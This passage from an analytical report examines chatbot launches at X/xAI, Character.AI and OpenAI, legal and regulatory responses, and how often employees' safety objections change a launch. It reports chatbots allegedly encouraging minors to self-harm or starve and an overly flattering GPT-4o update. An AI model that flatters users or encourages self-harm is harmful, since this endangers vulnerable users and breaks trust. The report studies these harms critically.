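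The rule about new functions makes the assessment a legally required part of a launch review. But a platform doesn't need the Commission's permission to launch, and the Act sets no numerical threshold for a "critical impact", so the platform first judges whether the duty applies. Snap's duty to consult the UK regulator about My AI similarly depended on how Snap rated the risk.

X published three annual risk reports without mentioning Grok as a risk, according to Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*. In one report, X classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item" because it judged its controls sufficient. Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, and that X had to include it either way. Her argument is convincing for the image editor, because people used it inside X and its results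 appeared there. X may have written a separate assessment before the December launch, but there is no public sign of one.

When it opened the investigation, the Commission said that the risks "seem to have materialised, exposing citizens in the EU to serious harm". It gave this as a reason to investigate, without ruling on whether X had broken the law. The case was still open on 3 December 2026.

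The Commission's case against Meta over scam advertisements suggests how the case against X may proceed and how long it may take. The Commission opened the Meta case in April 2024 but did not announce preliminary findings, including a poor risk assessment, until December 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). At the same pace, X would not receive preliminary findings until autumn 2028. Meta can now reply before any final decision, and a breach can cost a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. A fine that large could make companies more careful, but an investigation that starts after a launch can't protect the first people the product harms.

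A separate EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in early December 2026. Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed another rule when it had not fully enforced the existing one. One advantage of a ban over the assessment duty is that it doesn't depend on the company recognising that its product is risky.

### Character.AI's release in 2022

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded Character Technologies in 2021, after Google refused to release their earlier chatbot. They released Character.AI on the web on 16 September 2022 and as a phone app in May 2023. Users could talk to fictional characters, celebrities and characters other users had made. Until late 2025 the company relied on the birth date users typed in, so a child could easily pose as an adult.

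The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 8 January, is the most detailed court document on the release. The state alleges that the founders knew the product "was not ready for deployment", and that Shazeer approved and directed its release. The complaint doesn't describe a launch review or quote any test results, risk assessment or sign-off from 2022.

Kentucky bases its claim about readiness mainly on a research paper about Google's LaMDA that both founders had endorsed seven months before the release. According to the state, the founders had not completed the safety work that the paper called for. The paper is good evidence that they knew such chatbots could mislead and manipulate people, but weaker evidence about Character.AI itself, because it concerned another company's model and the startup might have done its own safety work.

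Kentucky also quotes the founders. In April 2023 Shazeer recalled deciding to build the product and "launch as fast as we can". Three months earlier he had said the most fun part was to "throw something out there and let people use it however they want". These remarks suggest that he valued speed and experiment over a long review, but he made them in interviews after the release, and they don't show which checks the company had carried out.

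In its complaint, the state mistakenly says that the founders left Google and started Character.AI after Blake Lemoine publicly claimed, in June 2022, that LaMDA was sentient. They left in 2021, the year the complaint itself gives for the company's founding. They could still have considered the controversy before their September 2022 launch.

Kentucky blacked out many passages of its January filing, then filed an unredacted version on 7 October. Horwitz (2026), in *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*, reports that the new version revealed complaints from users and conversations from 2025 in which chatbots allegedly encouraged self-harm or starvation. It is not clear how people produced these conversations. The readable parts of the January version quote no employee who objected to the launch, and Horwitz's report on the unredacted version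 mentions none. The users complained more than two years after the release, so their complaints are evidence of later warnings, not of a dispute before launch.

### The company's defence and the Setzer settlement

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide after months of conversations with Character.AI's chatbots. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google in October 2024. She alleged that the app was defective and had caused his death.

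Moen (2026) reports in *ai chatbot lawsuits* that the defendants argued that the US Constitution's protection of free speech barred all her claims, and that the app was not a product under product-liability law. Google said it had neither made nor distributed the app. These arguments concerned whether the law applied, so the company could make them without explaining how it had reviewed the launch. It has also said more generally that it prioritises its users' safety.

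In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to continue. She was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She treated the app as a product insofar as the claims concerned faults in its design, such as the alleged lack of age checks, rather than the ideas it expressed. She did not decide whether the design was faulty or had caused Setzer's death.

The case could then move to discovery, in which each side can demand the other's documents, and this might have produced the records of the 2022 launch. But on 7 January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle, and Garcia formally ended the case on 15 October. The terms are not in the public court file. Character.AI also resolved other families' claims as part of a wider settlement, so those cases will not go to a public trial either.

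### Limits for minors, and the bankruptcy

Character.AI added most of its known protections for minors more than two years after launch. Kentucky lists the main ones, many of which came soon after a lawsuit.

| Date announced | New limit or safeguard | Recent legal action |
|---|---|---|
| 22 October 2024 | Helpline message for users who mention suicide, a modified model for minors, and a notice after an hour's use | Garcia sued the same day |
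| 12 December 2024 | Minors can use only characters that staff have reviewed | Two Texas parents had sued three days earlier |
| 25 March 2025 | Parents can see how long a teenager spends with each character, but not the conversations | The Florida and Texas cases were continuing |
| 29 October 2025 | No open-ended chat for under-18s from 25 November, and new age checks | Three more families had sued in September |

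Character.AI could not have built the October 2024 safeguards in a day, and it said it had "recently" introduced the helpline message. It may already have been working on them, or it may have known that a lawsuit was coming. Legal pressure more clearly contributed to the 2025 ban, which the company attributed partly to regulators' questions about what teenagers might see (Fortune, 2025). It first limited under-18s to two hours of chat a day and planned to reduce that in stages.

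The ban was the strictest of these measures, but it still depended on identifying children correctly. Kentucky says children could get round it with a false birth date, and researchers for the television programme *60 Minutes* logged in with a fake age after the company announced its changes. A reporter could not reproduce the behaviour described in Kentucky's complaint (Oberoi, 2026, *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*), but one person's brief test is weak evidence about a service with millions of characters.

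Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy protection in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Two days later, 40 attorneys general told the court that any sale should address child safety and the private conversations the company had stored. They warned that the company's limits on minors were voluntary and incomplete, and that a buyer could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Their notice also alleged that the company had known its chatbots "posed serious safety risks", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). This allegation was not a finding by the court.

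### Comparing the two records

The public knows about objections at xAI because people who had worked there or at X talked to reporters. X also had its own safety teams, which had not built Grok but could see the danger in it. Character.AI was a new company whose founders designed the product and ran the business. Employees there may have had nobody independent to complain to, and may have raised any objections in unrecorded conversations.

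Kentucky's complaint mentions no internal objections, which is some evidence that there were none. The state had obtained company records, and its lawyers had strong reason to quote any employee who had warned against the launch, so they had probably not found such a warning when they wrote the complaint. But they may not have had the relevant messages from 2022, and the settlements removed another way to obtain them. This report therefore gives Character.AI's launch no outcome code, which does not mean that nobody objected.

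The speed of the two companies' responses is also weak evidence of which one listened more to its staff. xAI restricted its image editor within about three weeks, while Character.AI took more than three years to end open-ended chats with minors. Grok posted its images in public, where victims, researchers and regulators could see them immediately. Character.AI's conversations were private, and some parents learned what the chatbots had told their children only after a child had died.

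## OpenAI: the postponed adult mode

xAI and Character.AI restricted their chatbots after people had come to harm. With "adult mode", an option for erotic chat in ChatGPT, OpenAI met strong opposition from known objectors and then held the feature back. Sam Altman announced it in October 2025. Staff and appointed advisers objected, OpenAI postponed it twice, and in March 2026 the company suspended it indefinitely. The objectors got most of what they wanted, but so did investors who thought the feature wasn't worth the risk.

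### From announcement to suspension

In May 2024, OpenAI wrote that it was exploring whether it could allow erotica and similar material "in age-appropriate contexts" (Michigan Public, 2024). In August 2025, Altman seemed to oppose going far in that direction. He told a podcast he was proud that OpenAI had resisted temptations such as a "sex bot avatar", which might increase revenue but would conflict with its long-term goals (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025).

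Two months later, on 14 October, he announced on X that verified adults would be able to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. He hadn't told his employees beforehand, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation. Hours earlier, OpenAI had introduced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, a group of outside specialists, and the timing frustrated some staff.

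OpenAI first planned to launch adult mode in December, then in the first quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). In early March it postponed the launch again. Engadget's *OpenAI is reportedly pushing back the launch of its 'adult mode'* quotes a spokesperson saying the company wanted to focus on "work that is a higher priority for more users right now", such as making the chatbot more intelligent and more personal. In mid-March the Journal reported that OpenAI still hoped to release adult mode in about a month, as Futurism noted.

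On 26 March, Reuters' *OpenAI indefinitely pauses plans to release erotic chatbot, FT says* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had indefinitely shelved its plans for an erotic chatbot, which the company confirmed. OpenAI wanted to do long-term research on explicit conversations and emotional attachments before making any product decision, according to The Star's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026).

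As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that OpenAI has launched adult mode or set a new date. In September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), a Brazilian newspaper article, reported that ChatGPT still restricted erotic requests and that the project had no launch date. The best outcome code for now is *delayed*, although strictly that code is for products that launched late. If OpenAI abandons adult mode, the code becomes *stopped*.

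### The objectors and their authority

Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy, led the team that wrote the rules and safeguards for how people could use its products. She told colleagues that she opposed adult mode. She also thought OpenAI's measures against child exploitation material were too weak and doubted that the company could keep adult content away from teenagers, according to Landymore in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”*. She was much more senior than most known objectors at other firms, but no public account suggests that she could block a launch.

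Other employees, unnamed in press reports, warned that people might use the feature compulsively, drift towards more extreme material or neglect their real relationships. Some couldn't see how it served OpenAI's mission of building AI that benefits humanity. OpenAI debated internally whether to scrap the feature, according to Business Today (2026).

The Expert Council included specialists in psychology, children's health and computing. OpenAI introduced it in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025). The company said the members' role was to advise and ask questions, and added, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make".

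OpenAI briefed the council on adult mode in January 2026. All eight members warned against it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. The Decoder writes that they "voted" unanimously, but there may not have been a formal vote. OpenAI told them it planned to go ahead despite their concerns. No minutes of the meeting are public. These accounts all depend on the Journal's reporting, so they don't independently confirm it.

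### Dependence, minors and adult choice

The council feared that users would become emotionally dependent on a chatbot that talked to them like a lover. One member mentioned people who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, and said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The argument holds even without such extreme cases, because OpenAI had estimated, before offering erotic chat, that about 1.2 million users showed signs of heightened attachment to the chatbot. Sexual intimacy would probably strengthen some of these attachments, though nobody knew by how much.

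OpenAI planned to train its models to discourage exclusive emotional dependence and to encourage users to keep up their relationships with other people, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ Rollout Amid Internal Pushback and Tech Issues*. Adult mode would also begin with text only, without erotic images, voice or video. These safeguards might have helped, but it is hard to design a chatbot that plays someone's lover convincingly and also keeps that person from getting too attached.

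The council also expected minors to find ways to use the feature. Better age checks could at least partly address this objection, but even perfect ones would not help a lonely adult who came to prefer the chatbot to other people.

Altman based his case for the feature on adults' freedom to choose. He wrote that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world", and compared erotic chat to R-rated films, which American cinemas restrict by age, as Fortune (2025) reported. He said the company would still prohibit content that harmed others and respond appropriately to users in a mental health crisis.

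This argument is strong for written erotica, which adults can buy in a bookshop and novelists might reasonably want help with. It is weaker for a chatbot that acts as a sexual partner, because the chatbot, unlike a film, answers its users and can remember what they said last week. Adults could already get erotic chat from smaller companies and from xAI, but OpenAI would have offered it to far more people, including many who would never have looked for it elsewhere.

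OpenAI also had a commercial interest in this freedom. According to the Journal, Altman suggested that erotic content would increase growth and revenue. Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026) adds that he announced it amid reports that people were spending less time on ChatGPT. This interest gave OpenAI a reason to underestimate the risks, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

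### Age prediction and the 12 percent error

Adult mode depended on telling adults from minors, and users can lie about their date of birth. OpenAI therefore uses age prediction, software that estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. It uses signals such as the general topics a person talks about, the times of day they use ChatGPT and the age of the account, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. An adult mistaken for a minor can correct the error by giving a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside company. OpenAI said in 2025 that it would treat users as minors if it was unsure of their age (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*).

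The software can misclassify both adults and minors. After OpenAI began introducing it worldwide in January 2026, some adults complained that it had classified them as teenagers, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring*. That mistake is an annoyance, but classifying a child as an adult could have given the child access to erotic chat. According to the Journal, the software at one point misclassified about 12 percent of minors as adults. The Next Web reports an error rate of about 10 percent, but for users in general rather than minors. OpenAI told the Journal that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof. The company's public explanation of age prediction gives no error rate.

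About 100 million minors reportedly use ChatGPT each week. With an error rate of 12 percent, the software would misclassify about 12 million of them as adults.

Many of those 12 million minors wouldn't have wanted adult mode, and OpenAI might also have asked for proof of age, since Altman had promised the feature to *verified* adults. If a quarter of the 120 misclassified minors tried the feature and got in, that would be 30. If 2 percent of the other 880 got in by borrowing a parent's account, they would add about 18, for a total of 48. Both shares are invented, because nobody has published real ones. The error rate may also vary by age, since a 17-year-old probably uses ChatGPT more like an adult than a 13-year-old does.

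OpenAI could reduce the 12 percent of minors misclassified as adults by treating more doubtful accounts as teenagers', but more adults would then have to prove their age. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users in March 2026, with roughly eight adults for every minor, so the 1,000 minors in this example would correspond to about 8,000 adults. If a stricter setting halved the misclassified minors from 120 to 60 but also misclassified another 5 percent of adults, OpenAI would keep out 60 more minors and lock out 400 more adults until they verified their age.

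In August 2026, OpenAI began using age prediction to move every user it detected as under 18 to a version of ChatGPT without romantic language, according to Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens*. But identifying minors correctly doesn't guarantee that the system will protect them. Common Sense Media tested that version and found that its safeguards weren't working as promised, Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*.

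### Beiermeister's dismissal

OpenAI fired Beiermeister in early January 2026, after a leave of absence. The company said she had sexually discriminated against a male employee. She told the Journal the allegation was "absolutely false". According to Landymore, OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any concern she had raised at the company.

Beiermeister denies discriminating against anyone, and OpenAI denies that it fired her for objecting. Both could be telling the truth if the company believed a false complaint and acted on it. Landymore notes that she had started a mentoring programme for women at OpenAI and hints that this was connected to the allegation, but he gives no evidence.

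She objected before OpenAI fired her, so retaliation is possible. But the timing is weak evidence, because an executive in charge of product policy would probably object to some launches anyway. There is no public complaint, investigation report or court ruling that could settle the matter. Her dismissal, whatever the reason for it, may have made other employees more careful about objecting. It also removed the most senior known opponent of adult mode from the company more than two months before OpenAI suspended the feature.

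### Why OpenAI held the feature back

The press reports suggest several causes for the delays and the suspension, and there is some evidence for each of them.

| Possible cause | Evidence for it | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The Expert Council | All eight members opposed the plan, and OpenAI later said it would first study emotional attachment, one of their main concerns | OpenAI told them in January that it would go ahead |
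| Staff | Reuters cites employees' concerns in its account of the suspension | OpenAI kept working on the feature after employees objected |
| Age prediction | The software at one point missed 12 percent of minors | OpenAI defended its accuracy and still planned to launch |
| Unsafe replies | Models trained on sexual material also described incest and bestiality, and engineers struggled to filter this out | A technical problem explains a delay better than an indefinite suspension |
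| Investors | Some asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside", according to The Next Web | The sources are anonymous, and nobody has reported that investors demanded the suspension |
| Lawsuits | OpenAI listed lawsuits over users' deaths among the main risks to its business that same week | Adam Raine's parents had sued before Altman announced the feature |
| Competing priorities | OpenAI gave this reason in early March, and closed its video app, Sora, in the week of the suspension | A company may prefer this reason because it admits no safety problem |

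The timing suggests the objections were not the main cause. OpenAI had already missed its December launch date when it briefed the council in January, and it still intended to launch after hearing the council's unanimous warning. In mid-March it still expected to release the feature in about a month, but it suspended the plan within two weeks.

The advisers are not known to have changed their arguments during those two weeks, but OpenAI closed Sora, scaled back shopping in ChatGPT and turned its attention to business customers. Axios thought the company was preparing to go public. Gus Hurwitz, a legal scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, told Axios he would see the suspension "first as simply a pure business decision", because a company in that position doesn't want to frighten investors.

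But the Journal had made the council's warning public in the same two weeks, and OpenAI could ignore private advice more easily than a headline about a "sexy suicide coach". Jessica Ji, an analyst at CSET, told Axios that public pressure over child safety and mental health had been growing since Altman's announcement. The council may therefore have influenced OpenAI more through the press than in its meeting with the company.

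The investors' objection was partly about safety. According to TechSpot, they had seen the outcry over Grok's sexualised images, and OpenAI was already facing lawsuits over users' suicides. Even a small profit might have been worth having if adult mode had carried no risk of harming children or vulnerable adults. Staff and advisers had warned of those harms, and investors may have relied on the warnings when they judged the risk, although there is no direct evidence that they did.

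OpenAI's plan for more research is the best sign that the objections mattered. Earlier in March, it had planned to study the feature's long-term effects as one of several safeguards. After the suspension, it said the research would come before any decision to launch. That gave the people worried about dependence much of what they could have asked for. According to The Decoder, OpenAI also acknowledged in early March that internal concerns and technical problems had contributed to the postponement. But in the statement quoted by other outlets, the spokesperson mentioned only other priorities and the need for more time.

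A company that postpones a launch for business reasons can also present the delay as time for careful research. OpenAI has not publicly said what result would allow it to launch adult mode. After releasing an overly flattering model update in April 2025, it promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even without a precise measurement, but it is not known to have done so with adult mode. No report mentions that adult mode failed an evaluation that could block its launch, or that anyone refused to sign off on it.

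The objections probably made it easier for OpenAI to suspend adult mode. But staff and advisers had failed to change the plan in January, when the company still thought the feature was worth launching. Outsiders could judge the objections' influence much better if they knew who decided to suspend the feature in March and what that person had read.

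## How often internal objections change a launch

OpenAI's adult mode is one of the few launches that a firm held back after its own people objected. In three of the 12 documented cases of internal objections at the seven companies, the firm stopped, delayed or changed the product before release. In the other nine, it went ahead. The resulting 25 percent rate is not very reliable, because a few disputed cases could change it substantially and outsiders hear about only a small and unusual share of the objections employees raise.

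### Twelve documented objections

Each row covers an objection to one launch, sometimes from several people. "Overruled" includes cases in which the firm later reversed its decision, because users got the disputed product before the reversal.

| Objection | Objector's authority | Decision owner | First outcome | Later outcome | Apparent cause of later change | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
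| Google, Meena and LaMDA (to 2022): not safe or fair enough for the public | Executives who could refuse | The same executives | Stopped (Meena), delayed (LaMDA) | Google released Bard in 2023 | Competition from ChatGPT | Good on the refusals, weak on the motive |
| Google, Bard (2023): not ready | Two advisory reviewers | Unnamed senior leaders | Overruled | None known | – | Good, though the accounts conflict on how a manager edited the evaluation |
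| Microsoft, GPT-4 test in India (2022): OpenAI advised against it | Partner firm, formal power unclear | Microsoft | Overruled | None known | – | Good on the test, weak on the advice |
| Microsoft, Bing chatbot (2023): OpenAI urged a slower release | Partner firm, formal power unclear | Microsoft | Overruled | Partly reversed | Disturbing conversations with users | Fair: press report |
| Microsoft, Copilot Designer (2023): withdraw it | Engineer from outside the product team | Unnamed | Overruled | Partly reversed | Letter to a regulator and news coverage | Strong: named objector and letters |
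| Snap, My AI (2023): quick launch "reckless" | Senior engineering managers, power unclear | Unnamed executives | Overruled (provisional) | None linked to the objection | – | Weak: fragments in a complaint |
| OpenAI, GPT-4o (2024): too little time for tests | Safety staff, advisory | Unnamed leaders | Overruled | None for this launch | – | Fair: anonymous sources, partly confirmed |
| OpenAI, GPT-4o update (2025): felt "off" | Expert testers, advisory | Unnamed | Overruled | Reversed within days | Users' complaints | Strong: OpenAI's own account |
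| Meta, romantic characters presented as under 18 (2024) | Two heads of safety, advisory | Mark Zuckerberg | Changed, perhaps only on paper | Such characters still appeared in 2025 | – | Strong on the objection, weak on its effect |
| Meta, companions open to teenagers without parental controls (2024) | Head of global policy and other staff, advisory | Zuckerberg, by second-hand account | Overruled | Reversed for teenagers in 2026 | Press, senators and a lawsuit | Good: internal messages, partly second-hand |
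| xAI, Grok image editing (2025): open to sexual misuse | Safety teams at X, advisory at most | Probably Elon Musk | Overruled | Partly reversed within weeks | Public anger and legal threats | Fair: anonymous but consistent |
| OpenAI, adult mode (2025–26): dependence and access by minors | Vice president, staff and outside council, advisory | Unnamed | Delayed | Suspended indefinitely | Business priorities, investors and publicity | Good on the objections, weak on the cause |

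Three other episodes fall outside the count:

- Snap's risk form for My AI rated the remaining risk to teenagers as high, but no evidence shows that anyone meant the rating as an objection.
- Current and former employees criticised Meta's automated risk reviews as a system, without objecting to a particular launch.
- No internal objection to Character.AI's launch has become public.

In each of the three successes, someone with the power to refuse the launch already agreed with the objectors or came to want the same result. Google's executives refused Meena themselves, and Zuckerberg reportedly opposed underage characters too. Whoever suspended adult mode at OpenAI also had commercial reasons to do so. No public evidence shows that any of the nine overruled objectors could block the launch, except possibly OpenAI in its dealings with Microsoft. This is partly true by definition, since nobody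 can overrule a person who has the final say, but the public cases also include no clear example of an advisory reviewer persuading a reluctant decision-maker.

Outsiders seldom learn who owned the decision. Meta is the only firm where the person whose view decided the outcome can be identified from the record, and that evidence comes from other people's notes.

Five of the nine overruled objections preceded a full or partial reversal. Counting those as successes would raise the total to 8 of 12. But in all five cases, the firm acted after users, journalists, regulators or lawyers became involved. The earlier warnings may still have helped staff recognise the faults quickly, but no firm has said so. The reversals also came too late to protect people who had already used the product.

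### Recoding the disputed cases

With so few cases, each judgement about one of them matters. The next table changes one decision at a time.

| Change to the coding | Objections followed by a change before release |
|---|---|
| No change | 3 of 12 |
| Leave out Meena and LaMDA, because the executives who objected also made the decision | 2 of 11 |
| Treat the objection to Meta's underage characters as overruled, because such characters still appeared | 2 of 12 |
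| Treat the suspension of adult mode as purely a business decision | 2 of 12 |
| Accept Google's claim that it limited Bard in response to internal concerns | 4 of 12 |
| Add Mira Murati's objection to GPT-4 Turbo skipping OpenAI's joint safety review with Microsoft | 4 of 13 |
| Add Imagen, the image generator that Google held back after a review | 4 of 13 |
| Leave out the India test, Copilot Designer and My AI | 3 of 9 |

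OpenAI's advice about India is left out because the account of it is second-hand and the advice concerned a test rather than a launch. The Copilot Designer and Snap cases are left out because the engineer complained about Copilot Designer after its release, and Snap's managers may also have complained after release.

The number of successful objections would fall to 0 of 11 if all three changes that lower the count are right, and rise to 6 if all four of the others are. Neither extreme is very plausible, but a reasonable person could defend each of the changes.

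The count also includes any launch that changed after somebody objected, whatever the reason for the change. It isn't clear that an objection caused the change in any of the three successes. Google's executives also worried about the company's reputation and search business, Zuckerberg may have reached his view independently, and OpenAI was cutting back other consumer products when it suspended adult mode.

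Three of the 12 objections succeeded. If these cases were a random sample of all objections, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share that succeed would be about 5 to 57 percent. They are far from a random sample, so the real uncertainty is greater.

### Why the count is not an industry rate

Suppose employees at several firms raise 100 objections, of which 70 change a launch and 30 are overruled. An employee who got the feature fixed has little reason to call a reporter, so only 2 percent of the successful objections become public. Overruled objections lead to more resentment, leaks and lawsuits, so 20 percent of them become public.

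On average, the public then learns of 1.4 successful objections and 6 overruled ones. Successes make up about 19 percent of the public cases, although 70 percent of all objections succeed. A careful reader of the news would wrongly conclude that employees usually lose these arguments.

The same arithmetic works backwards. Let the odds be the number of successes divided by the number of failures. Then

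true odds = public odds × (share of overruled objections that become public ÷ share of successful ones that do)

In the 12 public cases, 3 objections succeeded and 9 were overruled. If overruled objections are ten times as likely to become public as successful ones, as in the example, the true ratio is 30 to 9, a success rate of about 77 percent. If they are three times as likely, the rate is 50 percent, and if both kinds are equally likely, it is 25 percent. Nobody knows how much more likely overruled objections are to become public, so the industry could be heeding a quarter of objections or three quarters.

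The ratio is probably above one, because lawsuits and investigations usually start with harm, and harm is more likely when a firm has ignored a good warning. It may be well below ten, because firms sometimes publicise cases where they acted on a warning. Google described how its reviewers held back Imagen, and Microsoft how its testers made an image filter stricter. Both companies had an obvious reason to publicise these cases, and little reason to disclose any in which they ignored a warning.

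A different bias makes the firms look better than they are. Some employees notice a danger and say nothing, or mention it informally but never write it down. Suppose that, besides the 100 objections, employees had another 100 serious concerns that they never recorded, and none of these changed a launch. The firms would still have heeded 70 percent of objections, but only 70 of 200 concerns, or 35 percent, would have changed a launch. Frightening employees can even raise the share of objections a firm heeds, because they will then object only when they are sure to win.

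### What surveys and interviews add

Researchers can ask employees about concerns that the press never reported. Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 software engineers in 2022 and interviewed 21 of them for *It's about power*. They asked whether the engineers had ever had ethical concerns about software they were asked to work on, and what happened next. The engineers came from firms of all sizes, and many of their concerns were not about AI.

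Managers dismissed some concerns even when the engineer had a solution. One engineer worried about an app that tracked workers' locations on their personal phones, and suggested turning off the tracking when employees left the work site. His manager agreed with the concern but rejected the fix as too much work. Another engineer warned that a rounding error in map coordinates could wrongly deny people flood insurance. The client said she didn't care, and his manager threatened to fire him.

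Other objectors got what they wanted. An engineer at a hospital software company refused to work on a rushed update that he thought would endanger patients, and management reconsidered whether it was needed. A researcher feared that software for identifying faces in a crowd of strangers would aid surveillance, so he told his managers that the team was too short of staff to build it. They switched to face verification, which checks only whether two pictures show the same person.

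The face-recognition case shows how a successful objection can go unrecorded. The company's records would probably list a staffing problem, and an outsider who read every document might never learn that anyone had an ethical concern. The product belongs under the outcome code *changed*, but nobody would know to include it there.

The engineers volunteered for the study because they had concerns, so Widder and colleagues say their results can't show how common any concern is. The study does show that some objections succeed quietly. It also suggests that an engineer's chances depend on how large a change they request. Managers readily fixed a bug in crane-safety software, but an engineer at a payday lender felt that objecting to its business model would mean asking the founders to close the company. Many objections to chatbots fall somewhere between these two. Parental controls can be added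 as a feature, but someone who objects to romantic companions for teenagers is objecting to the product itself.

### The pressure to launch

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. The responsible AI staff, whose job was to raise ethical concerns, found their colleagues friendly and often willing to help, but struggled when a recommendation threatened a launch date. A former engineer who had done ethics work said senior executives were sometimes unwilling to back the team when an ethical problem threatened to delay a product.

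The interviewees had more success early in a product's design, when a suggestion could still change its direction. Teams often consulted them only after training the model, when any serious change meant a delay. The chatbot cases fit this pattern. Google's two reviewers recommended blocking Bard the same month it came out, and OpenAI's testers raised their doubts when the flattering update was nearly ready.

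Objections were also hard to support with numbers. Some engineers who were told to test a model for fairness asked what score they had to reach, and the ethics staff often had no answer. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement said his team had to show that slowing the spread of harmful material would save more money than it cost. He never saw anyone produce evidence that strong. OpenAI's testers faced a similar problem when they felt that something was "off" but the A/B test results were good.

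Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews. Many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers, and four participants refused to be recorded. The people who agreed may have been unusually frustrated, or unusually secure in their jobs. Ali and colleagues also cite a survey in which 80 percent of people who audit algorithms said they had made recommendations that nobody carried out. That figure includes auditors who had only one recommendation out of fifty ignored, so the share of recommendations ignored could be much lower.

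*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) used semi-structured interviews to compare how companies organised responsible AI work with how practitioners wanted to organise it. The study examines which structures help or hinder that work and does not count objections. But it is an early sign that practitioners saw the problem as a matter of organisation as well as individual courage.

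The broadest evidence comes from *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies of people working in the industry. More than 120 of the studies mention that companies often give responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development. Many also report that leaders push back when such work would cost money or delay a launch. Startups seem to struggle more with this than large companies, because they have less money and fewer specialists.

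Companies have improved in some ways. In the earlier studies, one determined employee often did the fairness testing or documentation, if anyone did. Studies since 2023 describe more specialised jobs, routine tests and earlier discussions of possible harm. An employee in 2026 is therefore more likely to have an official way to raise a concern than one who worked on Meena in 2020.

The 161 studies don't show how often internal objections change a launch. Researchers used interviews in 106 of them, with an average of 27 participants, and ran controlled experiments in only two. They have shown many times that launch pressure exists, but they haven't followed a complete set of objections at one company and recorded what happened to each.

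### Managers who do not see themselves as gatekeepers

Employees with a concern often take it to the product manager and expect the manager to decide. In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 product managers in the United States and surveyed 303 people in product-management roles in several countries. The managers mostly saw themselves as "guardrails" who apply standards set by their leaders, and thought they had little independent power to stop a product. One said he trusted that other teams had already approved the tool.

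A concern can reach launch day undecided if the engineer expects the product manager to decide and the product manager assumes another team already has. That may be one reason so few decision owners are named in the 12 cases, though firms also have legal reasons to keep names out of public statements.

In the survey, 77 percent cited a lack of clarity about what "responsibility" looks like as a challenge, and 37 percent cited a lack of incentives. Only 14 percent had done red teaming or similar adversarial tests. Respondents whose companies had a policy on generative AI had about 14 times the odds of doing such tests as those whose companies had no supportive conditions. The paper describes this as "fourteen times more likely", which overstates the difference. If 5 percent of the comparison group ran the tests, 14 times the odds would mean about 43 percent of those with a policy did, which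 is nearly nine times the share. Companies that already cared about safety may also be more likely to write policies, so the policy need not have caused the testing.

Smith and colleagues classify delaying a product as an action that needs the organisation's support. Their survey had a large sample, but delay wasn't among the eight practices whose use it measured, so it can't show how often product managers postpone a launch.

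Research on "employee voice", or speaking up at work, suggests why the manner of an objection matters. In three studies published in 2012, the management scholar Ethan Burris found that managers were less likely to endorse ideas that challenged existing practice than ideas that supported it, and thought less of the employees who raised them. Stumpf found that some managers responded mainly to the facts of a suggestion and others mainly to the circumstances in which the employee made it. Neither studied chatbot launches, but safety objections usually challenge existing practice and often come at a bad time.

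One ethics employee told Ali and colleagues that she rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and instead offered to help them "make a better product". Her approach probably wins more changes than an angry memo would, but it leaves less evidence that anyone objected.

Many developers may not object at all. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) describes a survey of 421 developers, conducted by scholars at the University of Oslo and the Peace Research Institute Oslo. Over half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, and 74 percent said they would build a feature that restricted certain freedoms, such as a security tool for watching citizens. The second answer was hypothetical, and some developers may think such a tool is justified. Still, the survey is a reason to suspect that unspoken concerns far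 outnumber documented ones.

An executive quoted in the article suggested that employees who object ask for a different assignment. This can be good for the employee, but it usually leaves the product unchanged and takes someone who was worried about it off the team.

### Normalisation of deviance

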